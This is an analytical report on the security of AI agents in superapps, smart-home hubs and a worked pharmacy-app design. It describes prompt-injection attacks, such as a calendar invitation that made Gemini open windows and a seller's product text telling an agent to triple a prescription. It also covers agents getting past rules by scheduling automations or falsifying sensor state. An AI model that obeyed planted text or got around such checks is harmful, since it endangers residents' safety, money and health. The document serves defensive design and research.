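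A mini-app can use MAX's ordinary storage or its secure storage, which MAX encrypts. Russia's federal school portal used secure storage for a session key, but MAX received the key before encrypting it. This encryption may protect the key from someone who steals the phone, but not from MAX. A mini-app could bypass the bridge and store data in the web view, but that data also ends up in MAX's directory.

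The bridge let a mini-app call three functions in MAX, but let MAX run any code in the mini-app's page. The researchers saw MAX use this power to answer requests, measure loading times and replace the page's file-sharing function. The replacement sends the whole file to MAX before the user shares it, and silently drops files larger than 3 MiB. None of the mini-apps shared a file during the tests.

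According to the study's abstract, MAX can mediate mini-apps' network traffic even though their requests don't pass through MAX's own network code. The web view notifies MAX of each request, and MAX can then block or rewrite it. For one travel booking, the notifications alone revealed the flight, the dates, the hotel and who was travelling.

To log users in, MAX adds identity data to the address of each page it opens, including a user ID and a code for checking that nobody has altered the data. Because MAX generates this data itself, it could in principle do so for a user who isn't present. The team concludes that a malicious host could silently impersonate any user to any mini-app. The tests don't support a conclusion that broad, since a bank that also asks for its own password, or for approval on another device, would not rely on MAX's identity data alone.

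MAX also relays the user's decisions to mini-apps. For example, when a mini-app asks for the user's phone number, MAX shows the dialog and reports the answer, and the mini-app cannot check that the user gave that answer.

Priyanka and colleagues did not observe MAX using any of these powers maliciously. They say the same powers exist in every superapp. Their argument is persuasive for hosts built on Android's web views, because the powers come from ordinary Android functions rather than a flaw in MAX. But they tested only one host, and others may give mini-apps a different runtime or bridge.

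A web browser has similar power over the pages it displays, but people can switch browsers and still use the same bank's website. A parent whose child's school communicates only through MAX has to use MAX.

### An agent with the host's powers

The study is about the host and doesn't examine an AI agent, but it seems reasonable to infer that an agent run by a host could use the same five powers. It could read a mini-app's page directly, fill in a form by running code in the page, and act under the login the host supplies. It would need neither an accessibility service nor INJECT_EVENTS, because the host would be operating its own windows, and Android would treat the agent's actions as the tea app changing its own basket.

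Such an agent would also make indirect prompt injection more dangerous. A review planted in a restaurant's mini-app might lead the agent to open a bank's mini-app, and Android's sandbox would not separate the two mini-apps. Whether this attack works would depend on the limits the host puts on its agent.

Priyanka and colleagues do not trust a host to enforce its own limits, especially under government pressure, so their remedies rely on the operating system and app stores:

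- Android could let users cut off a superapp's internet access, or allow it only while they are using the app, and restrict what it does in the background.
- Android could show an indicator when the user enters a mini-app, warn when the host captures its screen, and list all mini-apps in the system settings with a way to revoke their permissions.
- The system could record each time the host reads or changes a mini-app's content, storage or traffic, in a log that the host cannot alter.
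- Each mini-app could have its own identity, process and storage, a protected connection to its server, and signed code that the server can verify.

Cutting off internet access would be the quickest of these measures to introduce, but a messenger is of little use without it. Separate identities would be the most effective, since Android could then ask the user whether a particular mini-app may use the camera, but they would require Android to run mini-apps in a new way. The team has built none of these measures.

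Separate storage would also stop the host's agent from taking an address from one mini-app's storage while working in another, but it would not check whether the agent's actions match the user's intent.

### WeChat's two modes

WeChat's owner, Tencent, opened its agent programme to mini-app developers on 8 June 2026. Caixin's *WeChat Opens AI Agent Ecosystem for Food Orders and Flight Bookings* (2026) names Meituan, Trip.com, Tongcheng and Didi among the first companies to test it. Developers have to authorize WeChat's AI before it can use their mini-apps, according to Cheng's *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (2026). Doubao's first phone, by contrast, operated apps without their developers' permission.

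WeChat offers developers two modes. In automatic mode, WeChat reads the mini-app's source code during review and works out how its AI can operate the pages. In developer mode, the developer builds the connection, and WeChat evaluates and reviews it before the AI may use it. A developer can turn on both modes at once, according to Coinlive's summary of WeChat's guide.

Developers write a Skill for the second mode. According to *mp-skills*, from Tencent's developer hosting service CloudBase, a Skill contains a description of the service, declarations of the functions that the AI may call, and the code that implements them. These declared functions are much like those in Android's AppFunctions, except that they run inside WeChat rather than in a separate app.

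The two modes give the developer of a tea shop's mini-app different ways to limit the agent:

| | Automatic mode | Developer mode |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent acts | It operates the mini-app's pages | It calls functions that the developer wrote |
| Who decides what it can reach | Mainly WeChat, through its analysis of the code | The developer, subject to WeChat's review |
| How to cap an order at five cups | Change the page or the shop's server | Refuse larger numbers in the ordering function |
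| How to keep it away from refunds | Add a step that only a person can complete, or leave the mode off | Declare no refund function |
| Work for the developer | Little | Writing, describing and maintaining the functions |

A cap in the ordering function affects only the agent, whereas a cap in the page also applies to an office manager who orders 40 teas by hand, unless WeChat notifies the shop that an agent is acting.

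Access to the source code should make automatic mode more reliable than reading a screen. The code can show that a button submits an order, whereas the Doubao assistant had to infer this from the button's appearance. But the code doesn't contain the menu or the customer reviews, which the shop's server sends while the mini-app is running, and an attacker can still plant instructions in either.

If both modes are on, an agent could get around the developer's limits by pressing the page's "plus" button when the ordering function rejects its request. A developer who needs a firm limit should enforce it on the shop's server, which receives the order in either mode.

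### Ordering a latte in developer mode

WeChat's developer guide, *运行机制*, describes how WeChat handles an order for a latte with less sugar. WeChat sends the user's words to its AI service, where a language model chooses the shop's order function. The phone runs the function in an environment that is separate from the ordinary mini-app and has its own set of permitted interfaces. The function obtains the user's identity from WeChat and creates an order on the shop's server. WeChat then shows the order as a card in the conversation.

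When the user taps "Confirm payment", WeChat sends that choice to the AI service as a message. The model then calls the payment function, which opens the WeChat Pay checkout. The user can therefore stop the order when the card appears or later at the checkout.

CloudBase (2026) says its service automatically adds the user's WeChat identifier when a Skill calls the developer's code on its servers. Because the model doesn't supply the identifier, a planted instruction can't make it place an order in another customer's name simply by giving it a different one. The shop still has to trust WeChat to provide the correct identifier, as MAX's mini-apps have to trust MAX.

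The tap on the card gives weaker protection than the checkout because the model makes the payment call. If planted text misled the model into treating the order as already confirmed, the model might call the function too early. The developer can prevent this by having the shop's server accept payment only for an order the user has confirmed, as long as the proof of confirmation doesn't come from the model. Without this check, the user would first notice the mistake at the checkout.

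Functions that cost nothing, such as cancelling a hospital appointment or changing a delivery address, never reach the checkout. They can still do real harm, so their developers need to add a confirmation step.

### What has launched since June

Tencent began testing Xiaowei, WeChat's own assistant, in June and aimed for a full public launch in the third quarter, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout*. It missed that target and was still widening a limited test when it published its results on 18 November, as DoNews (2026) reports in *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革*.

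Tencent told investors that its test of Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). That figure includes everyone who uses the assistant for any purpose, so it doesn't show how many let it act in mini-apps or how often it makes mistakes there.

### Commands from other companies' assistants

In June 2026 WeChat also began to accept commands from phone makers' assistants, starting with Honor's YOYO. Owners of compatible Honor phones can ask YOYO to start a WeChat voice or video call or to send a message, according to Caixin's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers’ AI Assistants* (2026). About half of Honor's active devices supported this at launch. Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, lists Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as the other phone makers due to support it.

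YOYO passes the request to WeChat through an agent-to-agent protocol, so it doesn't have to press buttons on WeChat's screen. The protocol is a set of rules that two companies' agents use to identify each other and exchange information. With it, WeChat can identify the assistant making the request, which it could not do reliably from simulated taps. It can also accept a request to call someone while refusing one to read a conversation or make a payment.

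Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, has called assistants that record the user's screen "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". The new arrangement addresses part of that objection, because an assistant can send a message without seeing the chats around it. But if YOYO picks the wrong contact named Anna, WeChat is unlikely to detect the mistake unless it also receives the user's original words.

Tencent decides which assistants may connect and what they may do, so it has the same conflict of interest Google has when it certifies rivals. The partners named in June are phone makers and do not include ByteDance, whose assistant clashed with WeChat in December.

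### A separate card for agents

WorkBuddy, Tencent's agent for desktop computers, can spend money through WeChat Pay. Caixin's *Tencent Lets AI Agent Make Purchases Through WeChat Pay* (2026) reports that Tencent announced the feature on 17 June 2026, starting with local services such as group-buying deals on Meituan. When a user asks for a nearby restaurant deal, WorkBuddy recommends one and starts a payment from a special AI card, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 18)* (2026). The user must confirm the payment on a phone before it goes through.

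By about September 2026, Tencent had extended the card beyond its own agent to two other agent platforms, DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw, and the card could pay for more than 700 services, according to TechNode. The card's money is separate from the user's main WeChat Pay account, and the user still confirms every payment.

These two rules suit agents that Tencent doesn't control, because neither depends on the agent's model behaving well. The separate balance limits the possible loss, but only if the card doesn't refill automatically from the main account. With 200 yuan on the card and no refills, for example, an agent that tries to place five unwanted orders of 60 yuan each can pay for at most three, even if the user approves all five.

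The user also confirms the payment on a different device from the one that runs the agent. An attacker who controls the computer can start a payment but can't confirm it on the phone. If the phone shows only the seller and the price, the user could spot an inflated bill but not a voucher for the wrong branch or the wrong day.

The balance is the only spending cap that Caixin and TechNode describe, and neither mentions a rule on who bears the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing. A confirmation on the phone might make it harder for the user to get the money back, since the seller and Tencent can both cite it. But it's weak evidence of what the user wanted if people approve payments as readily as participants in Yan's experiment approved actions they hadn't requested.

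### Who checks the host

A host is well placed to provide a mediation layer. It can identify which account made the request and keep the user's original words. In developer mode it receives the function's parameters, and it can record which mini-app supplied each piece of text. Android has almost none of this information, and each app's developer has only the part that concerns that app.

The host can also apply one rule to every service. WeChat could require the user to confirm each time its agent sends an address from one mini-app to another, or it could stop the agent, for all users at once, from using a dishonest mini-app. Small developers would get protections they could not build themselves.

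But nothing outside the host checks whether the host follows its own rules. The host displays the confirmation prompt, passes the user's answer to the mini-app and keeps the record. If a user says the agent ordered without permission, the main evidence comes from the company that ran the agent. That company may also have a financial interest in the order. Tencent, for example, sells advertising and charges for payments. Its agent could favour one tea shop over another without breaking any Android rule or disobeying a request for "a small tea".

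The WorkBuddy card has the same limit. It protects the user from an agent that runs on a computer, but WeChat still holds the money, handles the confirmation and keeps the record. The card therefore does not protect against a dishonest or coerced host, the case Priyanka and colleagues consider.

Their strongest remedy, having Android isolate each mini-app from the host, would also conflict with automatic mode, because WeChat's agent could no longer freely read and operate the mini-app's pages. Android would need a new permission to allow that access, and could then ask the mini-app's developer as well as the user to grant it. Developer mode would fit more easily with isolation, since the agent needs only the functions the developer chooses to expose.

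China's notice of November 2026 may not cover WeChat's agent or mini-apps. It concerns devices sold with an agent installed, while WeChat's agent comes with an app. It also has app stores collect developers' consent, but WeChat distributes the mini-apps itself.

Companies that run mini-apps can add some checks outside the superapp without waiting for changes to Android. They can set limits on their own servers and record what the agent requests. A bank can also ask customers to approve large transfers in its separate banking app, which shows the payee and amount from the bank's own records. Android isolates that app from the superapp, so the superapp could not read the approval screen or respond for the customer unless it had permission to operate other apps.

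## A smart-home agent on Home Assistant

Home Assistant is open-source software that turns a small computer into a smart-home hub. Like a superapp's host, the hub connects many separate services and applies its own rules to what each request may do. An agent connected to it can unlock a door without permission from Android or iOS, and a phone, if one is involved, only relays the request.

### How a command reaches a lamp

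Home Assistant represents each thing it can read or control as an entity, such as a lamp, a lock or a temperature sensor. Suppose someone tells an agent to turn off the bedroom lamp:

1. Software turns the speech into text, and the language model chooses an action and an entity.
2. The agent sends both to the hub with an access token, a string of characters that shows which user's account it is acting for.
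3. The hub checks the token and the account's rights.
4. An integration, which is the code for that kind of device, passes the command to the lamp, often by radio.

The third step is the closest equivalent of a phone's permission check. Every call to Home Assistant's *REST API*, a web interface for other programs, must include a token that the user creates on a profile page. According to a copy of the documentation on Mintlify, programs can use the API to read and set entity states, trigger events and call services such as unlocking a door.

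One token covers many devices because it is tied to a person rather than a task. Home Assistant (2019) describes three standard user groups: administrators, ordinary users and read-only users. All three can see every entity, and all but the read-only users can control them. If a resident creates a token so that an agent can dim the lamp, the same token normally works on the front door. If it is a long-lived token, it lasts ten years, according to Home Assistant's *Authentication API*.

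According to its developer documentation, Home Assistant can check a user's right to read, control or edit each entity separately. A household could therefore give its agent an account with narrower permissions, but someone has to define them.

### Over-privileged apps on SmartThings

Smart homes had this problem before they used language models. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. An app requested capabilities, such as "lock" or "battery", and the user picked a device that supported each one. The lock capability covered both locking and unlocking, so an app that locked the door at night could also unlock it. Once the user had picked a device, the app could use all of that device's capabilities, including ones the app had not requested.

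The study found that 55% of the apps did not use all the operations their capabilities allowed, and that 42% received capabilities they had not explicitly requested or used. Developers often had no way to request less access.

The team built four attacks. In one, an app that claimed to monitor batteries read a door lock's PIN codes as the owner set them and sent them by text message. In another, the team planted a new PIN through an existing app that had not requested permission to set codes. The other two used forged events, one to stop an app that simulates activity while the owners are on holiday and one to set off a false fire alarm.

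*Tyche* (2018), a proposal for risk-based permissions, attributes part of the problem to smart-home platforms copying smartphone permission models. These models don't account for how much the operations of a single device can differ in risk. For example, unlocking the front door by mistake can let in a burglar, which is worse than the nuisance of locking it by mistake.

On SmartThings, excess permissions caused harm when an app was malicious or had an exploitable flaw. An agent might misuse any permission it holds after reading one sentence that an attacker planted.

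### An agent with a privileged user's access

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected agents to a working Home Assistant installation. They built the agents' tools on its REST interface, which covers devices, integrations and automations (rules the hub runs by itself, such as turning on the hall light at dusk).

Home Assistant already had an interface for language models, called Assist. Through it, a model can make only predefined kinds of requests about entities the user has exposed to it, and it cannot do administrative work. The researchers found this too narrow because they wanted agents that could repair a broken automation as well as switch on a lamp.

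Home Assistant's *Ollama*, a guide to running models at home, now describes a broader built-in option too, which weakens that reason for using REST:

| Interface | What the agent can reach | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in "Device control" tools | Entities that the user exposes to Assist | No administrative tasks |
| Built-in "Home Assistant" tools | Everything | Administrators only, and not through a room's voice device |
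| The study's REST tools | Devices, integrations and automations | No access to the operating system or network settings |

The researchers gave the agent a temporary token that imitated a privileged user's access and that a person could revoke at any time. They connected a real smart light and some dummy devices, but nothing critical. When they asked for information from the restricted part of the system, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed, because none of them could access that part.

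No comparable boundary separated one device from another. If the house had contained a smart lock, the same kind of token would presumably have opened it. Revoking a token only blocks later commands, and a single command is enough to open a lock.

### Faults, not attacks

The study tested whether agents could do their job, and included no attempts to deceive them. One test used 250 tasks from HomeBench, an existing benchmark. Each task is a request that involves several devices and has some parts that cannot be carried out. The other test used 25 fault scenarios, such as a power failure, a cloud outage or two sensors with conflicting readings. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote these scenarios, and the researchers checked each one.

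They scored answers by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the agent's commands that were correct) with recall *R* (the share of the correct commands that it gave):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On the HomeBench tasks, the best of six models scored 89.9% after the researchers automatically optimized its instructions. The fault scenarios were much harder, with scores from 33% to 49% and margins of error of 5 to 10 points.

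Averaged over the six models, agents that acted in a loop, observing the result of each step, scored 43.5% on the faults, while unmodified models that answered once scored 43.4%. Agents that also noted their own mistakes in the loop scored 42.3%. These figures barely support Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that agents acting in a loop did better than models that answered once.

F1 is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose the right response to "I'm going to bed" is to lock the front door and turn off the heater. An agent that does both, and also unlocks the back door, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its score is 80%. It would score the same if the extra command had turned on a lamp.

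*SMH-Bench* (2026), a larger benchmark with 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, checks that the agent leaves unrelated devices alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the 13 models, at 85.2%. In the same setting, it completed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of tasks that involved scheduling an automation. A scheduling mistake is worse than it looks because a faulty automation can repeat the error every day without anyone speaking to the agent.

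### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini open an apartment's windows, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights. The attacker needed the victim's email address and the ability to send a calendar invitation, and the victim's calendar settings had to let the invitation in.

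The attack exploited how Gemini divided its work. A central model received the user's request and called specialized agents, including one for the calendar and one for Google Home. Google did not let these agents call each other or share their working context, so text in a calendar entry could not directly start the home agent. But the central model received whatever the calendar agent reported.

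The researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed the title to the central model along with the real appointments. The instructions told the model to wait until the user next said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home agent to open a window. The central model was then responding to the user's own message, so the rule against agents calling each other did not apply.

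Every component acted within its permissions. The calendar agent read the calendar, and the home agent accepted a command from the only model authorized to issue it.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 threats by likelihood and harm. They rated the attack that opened a window as critical, because a burglar could climb in, and the attacks on the boiler and lights as high. According to the abstract, 73% of the threats were high to critical, but the paper's list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The team filmed the attacks on its own accounts and reported no success rates, so the work shows that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were.

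The researchers told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, it described three kinds of fix:

- stronger requests for confirmation before sensitive actions;
- stricter handling of web addresses;
- classifiers that look for planted instructions.

Google said it had tested the fixes internally and deployed them to all users before the researchers published. The confirmations matter most for home devices, but they help only if Google counts opening a window as sensitive and the user reads the question.

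One of the further defences Nassi and colleagues proposed would run a request twice, with and without the outside data, and ask the user if the resulting actions differed. Without the invitation, saying "thanks" opens no window, so the comparison would expose the attack. The check would also interrupt someone who wants the heating to come on before their last meeting ends, because that request depends on the calendar. The researchers lowered the window attack's risk rating from critical to medium, assuming all their main defences were in place. They based this on how much expertise and preparation an attacker would then need, and did not attack a defended system.

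### Speech and text inside the room

Instructions can also reach a home agent through its microphones and cameras, even when nobody intends an attack. If a character in a film says "turn off the lights", or one person tells another to call the doctor, the agent may take the words as a command.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambient multimodal prompt injection. It presents a small benchmark and a framework for deciding whether to act, refuse or ask the user, but not a working defence.

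The researchers acted out and recorded 17 short scenes in a home, and added two still images. The agent should act in three of the scenes, including a real fall, but not in the other 14, such as one where a yoga pose resembles a fall. They compared conventional detectors, such as wake-word recognition, with single models that process video or sound, and with groups of models that vote or divide the work.

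| Approach | Acted when it should not have | Acted when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 |
| Vision model | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| One model judging two others | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 |

The specialist roles had the highest accuracy, 82.4%, because they refused everything, including help for the person who had fallen. Every setup with a language model missed the fall. Adding a transcript made the vision model less safe, apparently because the transcripts contained errors.

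Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors and models complement each other. A selector that always chose the better of the two answers would get 16 of the 17 scenes right, or 94.1%. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit and that they did not build the selector. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the detectors always acted and the vision model never did. A perfect selector choosing between "always act" and "never act" would score 100% without any detector or model.

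The researchers wrote down what a typical detector would do in each scene rather than testing real products, and every scene included something that would trigger one. They tested open models of modest size, so stronger models may refuse less. Their separate reporting of mistaken actions and missed actions is still useful, because an agent that never acts can leave someone lying on the floor.

### The same command in four situations

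*Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (2018) gives unlocking the door when the user is away as an example of how someone could abuse a function that a smart home needs. Whether unlocking is dangerous depends on facts that are not in the command:

| Situation | What unlocking the front door does |
|---|---|
| The owner stands outside with heavy bags at 18:00 | Lets the owner in |
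| The house is empty and the owner is in another city | May let a stranger in |
| The family is asleep at 03:00 | Leaves the house open overnight |
| The smoke alarm is sounding | May help rescuers get in |

In each case the hub can receive the same action for the same lock with the same token. The house is empty in the first two cases, so a rule against unlocking an empty house would lock the owner out. The rule also has to use the owner's location.

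Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, wrote ten formal rules for a simulated home, which they used to look for unsafe combinations of devices. One says that the window must be closed whenever the home is in "away" mode:

$$\Box\,(HomeMode = Away \rightarrow Window = Closed)$$

The square means "at all times". The heater rule shows how easily a translation into logic can go wrong. As worded, the rule says the heater should be off when the temperature is above a threshold *and* nobody is home. The formula joins the two conditions with *or*, so it also requires the heater to be off in an empty house during a hard frost, when the pipes might freeze.

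An agent needs rules that run before an action. The following three are examples:

| Rule | What it uses | An action it refuses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door or open a window only if a resident's phone is at the house | Device state | A calendar invitation opens the bedroom window while everyone is at work | The same invitation while someone is home |
| Never unlock a door between 23:00 and 06:00 | Time | A voice in a late film says "unlock the back door" | The same film at 20:00 |
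| Accept new automations only from a resident signed in on their own phone | The speaker's identity | A guest tells the kitchen speaker to unlock the door every Friday at 16:00 | Planted text that the agent reads while working for a resident |

The second rule will occasionally lock out a resident who comes home late, and that resident will need a key. People inside must also always be able to open the door by hand.

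### Where the rules have to run

These rules belong in a mediation layer. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) likewise calls for fixed checks on what a model proposes. The layer should also hold the access token, because an agent that has the token and can send its own web requests can bypass the layer and contact the hub directly.

Home Assistant offers some of the necessary parts. According to its developer documentation, an integration can choose which tools are available for each request based on the device that sent it, so the agent could have no tool for the lock when a request comes from the kitchen speaker. A household can also expose a script, which the model can call as a single tool, according to Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents*. A script called "let me in" could check the owner's location before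 unlocking the door, while the lock stays hidden from the agent. Exposing fewer entities may also improve accuracy, since Home Assistant advises people experimenting with models on their own hardware to expose fewer than 25.

Developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, and Home Assistant assumes the riskier case if they don't. The label is meant to help the model decide when to call the tool, but it doesn't block any calls.

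An agent can use automations to get around rules that check only direct commands. For example, an agent that may not unlock the door at 03:00 could create an automation that unlocks it at that time. *A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (2018), which examined the Nest and Philips Hue platforms, used home routines to influence one product through access to another. The hub should therefore apply the rules again when the automation runs.

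### Several people, one agent

A phone usually has one owner, but a home may be shared by adults, children and lodgers, and visited by guests and cleaners. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to applications built around agents, states the principle that access must stay within the authority of whoever makes the request. An agent with a single token violates this principle because the hub attributes every request to the token's owner. If a guest asks the agent to open the garage, the agent acts as a confused deputy, using the owner's rights to carry out the guest's request.

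The agent could instead use a separate account for each person, but it would have to identify who is speaking. Home Assistant attaches a user ID to actions, which works when someone types in an app under their own login. For a spoken request, the information Home Assistant passes to a tool includes the device that picked it up but has no separate field for the speaker. Voice recognition could identify the speaker, though a recording might fool it. Treating every voice in a shared room as a guest's is safer, but residents would then have to use their phones for anything important.

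Knowing who each person is doesn't settle disagreements between people with equal rights. If one adult wants the bedroom at 18 degrees and the other wants it at 22, the agent can match either person's intent but not both. *PromptShield Home* includes a scene in which occupants disagree, and the correct answer there is to ask or do nothing.

Some attackers live in the house or know the people who do. Nassi and colleagues mention a spouse who wants to track a partner's location. Even read-only access is sensitive in a home, because a door sensor's history shows when each person came and went.

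### Effects that nobody can undo

A shop can refund a wrong order, but the effects of a smart-home action can be harder to undo. Nassi and colleagues suggest a button that reverses the agent's last action, which works well for a lamp. It can also close a window the agent opened, but it can't undo a break-in that happened while the window was open.

Asking the user for approval is the usual safeguard against irreversible actions, but it works less well in a home than on a phone. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) criticizes an earlier system, ContexIoT, for asking users to approve actions as they happened. The prompts made automation less useful, and waiting for a slow answer could exceed the 20 seconds that SmartThings allowed an app's code to run. A hub also needs a safe default for each device when nobody answers. Refusing the action is right for a door, but refusing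 a heating command in January may cause a pipe to burst.

### Sensors that outsiders can influence

Context rules are only as reliable as the facts they use. Someone can shout through an open letterbox or play a recording near a window. The forged events on SmartThings required no special permission for the devices involved. If a rule unlocks the door whenever the smoke alarm sounds, an attacker who can fake the alarm can unlock the door.

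The agent might change those facts. Home Assistant's REST interface can both read and set the recorded state of an entity, so an agent with access to the set function could mark the owner as at home and then pass a rule that requires the owner to be there. The code that enforces the rules should block the agent from using that function.

For risky actions, the rules can require two signals that an outsider would have to fake separately, such as the owner's phone being near the door and a code typed on the lock. This makes an attack harder but the door less convenient, since an owner carrying heavy bags has to put them down to type the code.

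## Building an agent into one app or device: a worked design and its limits

A company that builds an agent into a single app controls more than a household with a hub does, because it writes the agent's tools, the app's screens and the server code. The following design is for an invented pharmacy whose customers can reorder repeat prescriptions by talking to an agent in its app. Nadia, the customer in the examples, takes 5 mg tablets of amlodipine for high blood pressure.

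The agent runs inside the pharmacy's app and uses Nadia's login. As with the tea order, the operating system can't distinguish her choice of medicine from the agent's. Neither can the pharmacy's server, because both kinds of order arrive as the same message under the same login.

### Seven controls

Apple tells developers to start with deterministic protections, which give the same result for the same input, because these are easier to audit, according to Blake Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*. Most of the pharmacy's controls are of this kind. The first is a short list of typed tools:

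| Tool | What the model supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| List prescriptions | Nothing | Each medicine, strength and number of refills left |
| Look up a product | A product number | A description and the stock level |
| Draft a refill | A prescription number, a number of packs and the number of a saved address | A draft order with a price |
| Track an order | An order number | The delivery status |

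The model can't enter a medicine's name, a dose or a street address, because no tool accepts one. It also has no tool for submitting an order. The app refuses any tool call that is not on the list. Apple's sample code for a tea-ordering agent instead asks the user to confirm one named tool and lets all the others run. That is fine in a demonstration with one risky tool, but a developer who later adds another risky tool could forget to include it in the check.

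Narrow tools are safer than a general tool with a filter. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product, a coding assistant, could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those commands could start other programs, and the researchers used them to take over the machine.

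The second control keeps credentials away from the model. The app's ordinary code adds the login to a request after the model has chosen a tool, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. The server also issues the agent a separate login that lasts ten minutes and only lets the agent read information and save drafts. This login lets the server distinguish the agent's drafts from orders that Nadia makes by hand.

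The third control is a set of limits on each draft:

- The medicine must have an active prescription with refills left.
- The quantity can't exceed one refill, and the last supply must be due to run out within seven days.
- The address must be one that Nadia saved by hand and has used before.
- The agent's drafts can't total more than 40 euros a day. For anything dearer, Nadia has to use the ordinary checkout.

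The server enforces these limits because an attacker who alters the app could remove any check inside it. The pharmacy can also change the server's rules for all customers at once.

Fourth, the pharmacy restricts where the agent can send data. Android's internet permission doesn't limit an app to particular servers, so the app's own code must contact only the pharmacy's server and, if the model runs in the cloud, the model's provider. The chat screen needs the same restriction. If it loaded pictures from any website, planted text could make the model display a picture from an attacker's site, with the name of Nadia's medicine hidden in the picture's web address. Pirch and colleagues note more generally that an attacker who meets a filter on one channel will try another. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested had no restrictions on outgoing connections.

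The fifth control is confirmation. The app shows the medicine, strength, number of packs, address and price in a fixed template, which it fills from the draft on the server. It highlights anything that differs from Nadia's last order. When she taps "Confirm", the app sends the draft's number under her own login, and the server rejects the order if the draft has changed since she saw it. An assistant that operates the phone's screen could press the button too, so the app also asks for a fingerprint.

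Confirmation has to come this late to be useful. An attacker could hide instructions in a problem report that the coding assistant would read but the user would never see. Yet the assistant's developers told IBM's researchers that a user who asked it to look at a report was consenting to everything it then did.

The sixth control is a server log of Nadia's words, each tool call with its values, the server's decisions, the model version and the order she approved. Because the log reveals which medicines she takes, the pharmacy should encrypt it and delete it once it is no longer needed for complaints. Temporary files need the same care. In the second IBM test, data from earlier sessions stayed on the system, where another user might have been able to read it.

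The last control is an off switch. The server can stop accepting the agent's login, for Nadia or for everyone, without an app update, and customers can still order by hand. The switch can't recall a parcel, so the pharmacy waits 30 minutes before it dispenses an order the agent started.

### Three orders

In the simplest case, Nadia says, "Reorder my amlodipine." The agent finds her prescription for 5 mg tablets, which has two refills left, and drafts a 6-euro order for one pack, to be delivered to her home address. The order is within every limit. Nadia reads the draft and confirms it with her fingerprint.

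The planted instruction comes from a vitamin seller. The pharmacy also sells other companies' products, and those companies write the descriptions. Nadia asks whether a vitamin is in stock, and its description includes an instruction for assistants to triple the customer's next prescription and send it to a collection point in Harbour Street. If the model follows the instruction, it can't enter Harbour Street, because the tool accepts only saved addresses. It can ask for three packs, but the server rejects the request. The worst order it could still draft is one Nadia might have placed herself, such as a normal refill to her previous flat if that address is still saved, and she could notice the address before confirming.

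The controls apply to the agent's actions, but not to what it tells Nadia. The same seller could make it say that her doctor has doubled her dose, and she might take two tablets without ordering anything. The app can show dosage instructions directly from the pharmacy's records in a separate panel and tell customers to ask a pharmacist about doses, but the model could still write the false sentence.

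In the third case, Nadia's doctor has raised her dose to 10 mg. She asks for "the ten milligram amlodipine", but the agent misreads the dose and chooses the 5 mg prescription. If the doctor has cancelled the old prescription, the server refuses the draft. If both prescriptions are active, the draft passes every limit, because the medicine, quantity, address and price are all valid. Nadia can then catch the mistake only on the confirmation screen, and people often approve requests without checking carefully.

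The pharmacy could add a rule for this error. Whenever a customer has active prescriptions for two strengths of one medicine, the app would show both and have the customer choose. A second model that compares the draft with the request, as Aura's validator does, might also detect the error, since Nadia said "ten".

A mix-up between two medicines is harder to catch. Suppose Nadia also has prescriptions for hydralazine, for blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, for itching. She asks for one, and the speech recognition software transcribes the other. The second model receives the same faulty text, so it can't detect the mismatch. The server receives a valid refill request for a medicine Nadia takes. If she approves it without reading the name, she gets the wrong tablets.

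The pharmacy also has to test whether the controls work as designed. NowSecure's *iOS 27 Security* (2026) argues that a developer's assurances can't establish this, and that someone has to attack the running app. NowSecure sells app security testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but IBM's results support the advice. Both products came from companies with formal security reviews.

### Isolation inside an app

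The operating-system sandbox separates the pharmacy's app from other apps, but it doesn't separate the agent from the rest of the app. If a malformed document exploits a bug in the code that reads it, the attacker's code could reach Nadia's login. Android and iOS let developers move the document-reading code into a more restricted process.

On Android, a developer can mark a background component, called a service, as isolated. According to Google's *service element*, the service then runs in a process with no permissions of its own, and the app can communicate with it only through the service's interface. Android has supported this since version 4.1, according to Mozilla's *Isolated Processes and App Zygote Preloading on Android*. Developers can also put a service in a separate process without marking it as isolated, which helps contain crashes but leaves the service with the app's permissions.

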